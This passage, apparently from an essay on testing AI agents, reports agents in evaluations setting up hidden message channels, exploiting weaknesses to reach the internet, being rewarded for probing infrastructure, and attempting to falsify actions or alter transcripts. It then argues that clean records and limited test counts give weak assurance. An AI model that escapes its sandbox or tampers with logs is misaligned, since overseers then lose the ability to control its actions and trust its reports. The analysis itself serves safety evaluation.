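- On 7 July, it resumed the evaluations. By the next day, agents had found another way to exchange messages, and they went on to exploit a different weakness to reach the internet.

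The agents that restarted the message board had trained while the earlier one existed. OpenAI also found that probing infrastructure had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that this sometimes earned a reward. Closing the old routes changed the environment but not the policy that had learned to look for them. Similarly, the coding model turned to a third weakness after researchers had repaired two.

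The records must also be reliable. OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify actions, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR, however, reports altered outputs in the transcripts it examined. The reports do not resolve this difference. If an agent can change the records, a clean record may mean only that the agent has hidden the path.

Finally, tests have to be extensive enough for the planned use. If an agent takes no unmodelled route in 1,000 independent tests, it could still take one in about 0.3% of runs, since at that rate there is a 5% chance that 1,000 tests would find none. At the same rate, 10,000 later runs would include about 30 failures. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in 10,000 runs is at most 1%, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure under the same conditions. Even those tests would not cover a more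 capable agent, because it could try plans that the tested one never considered.
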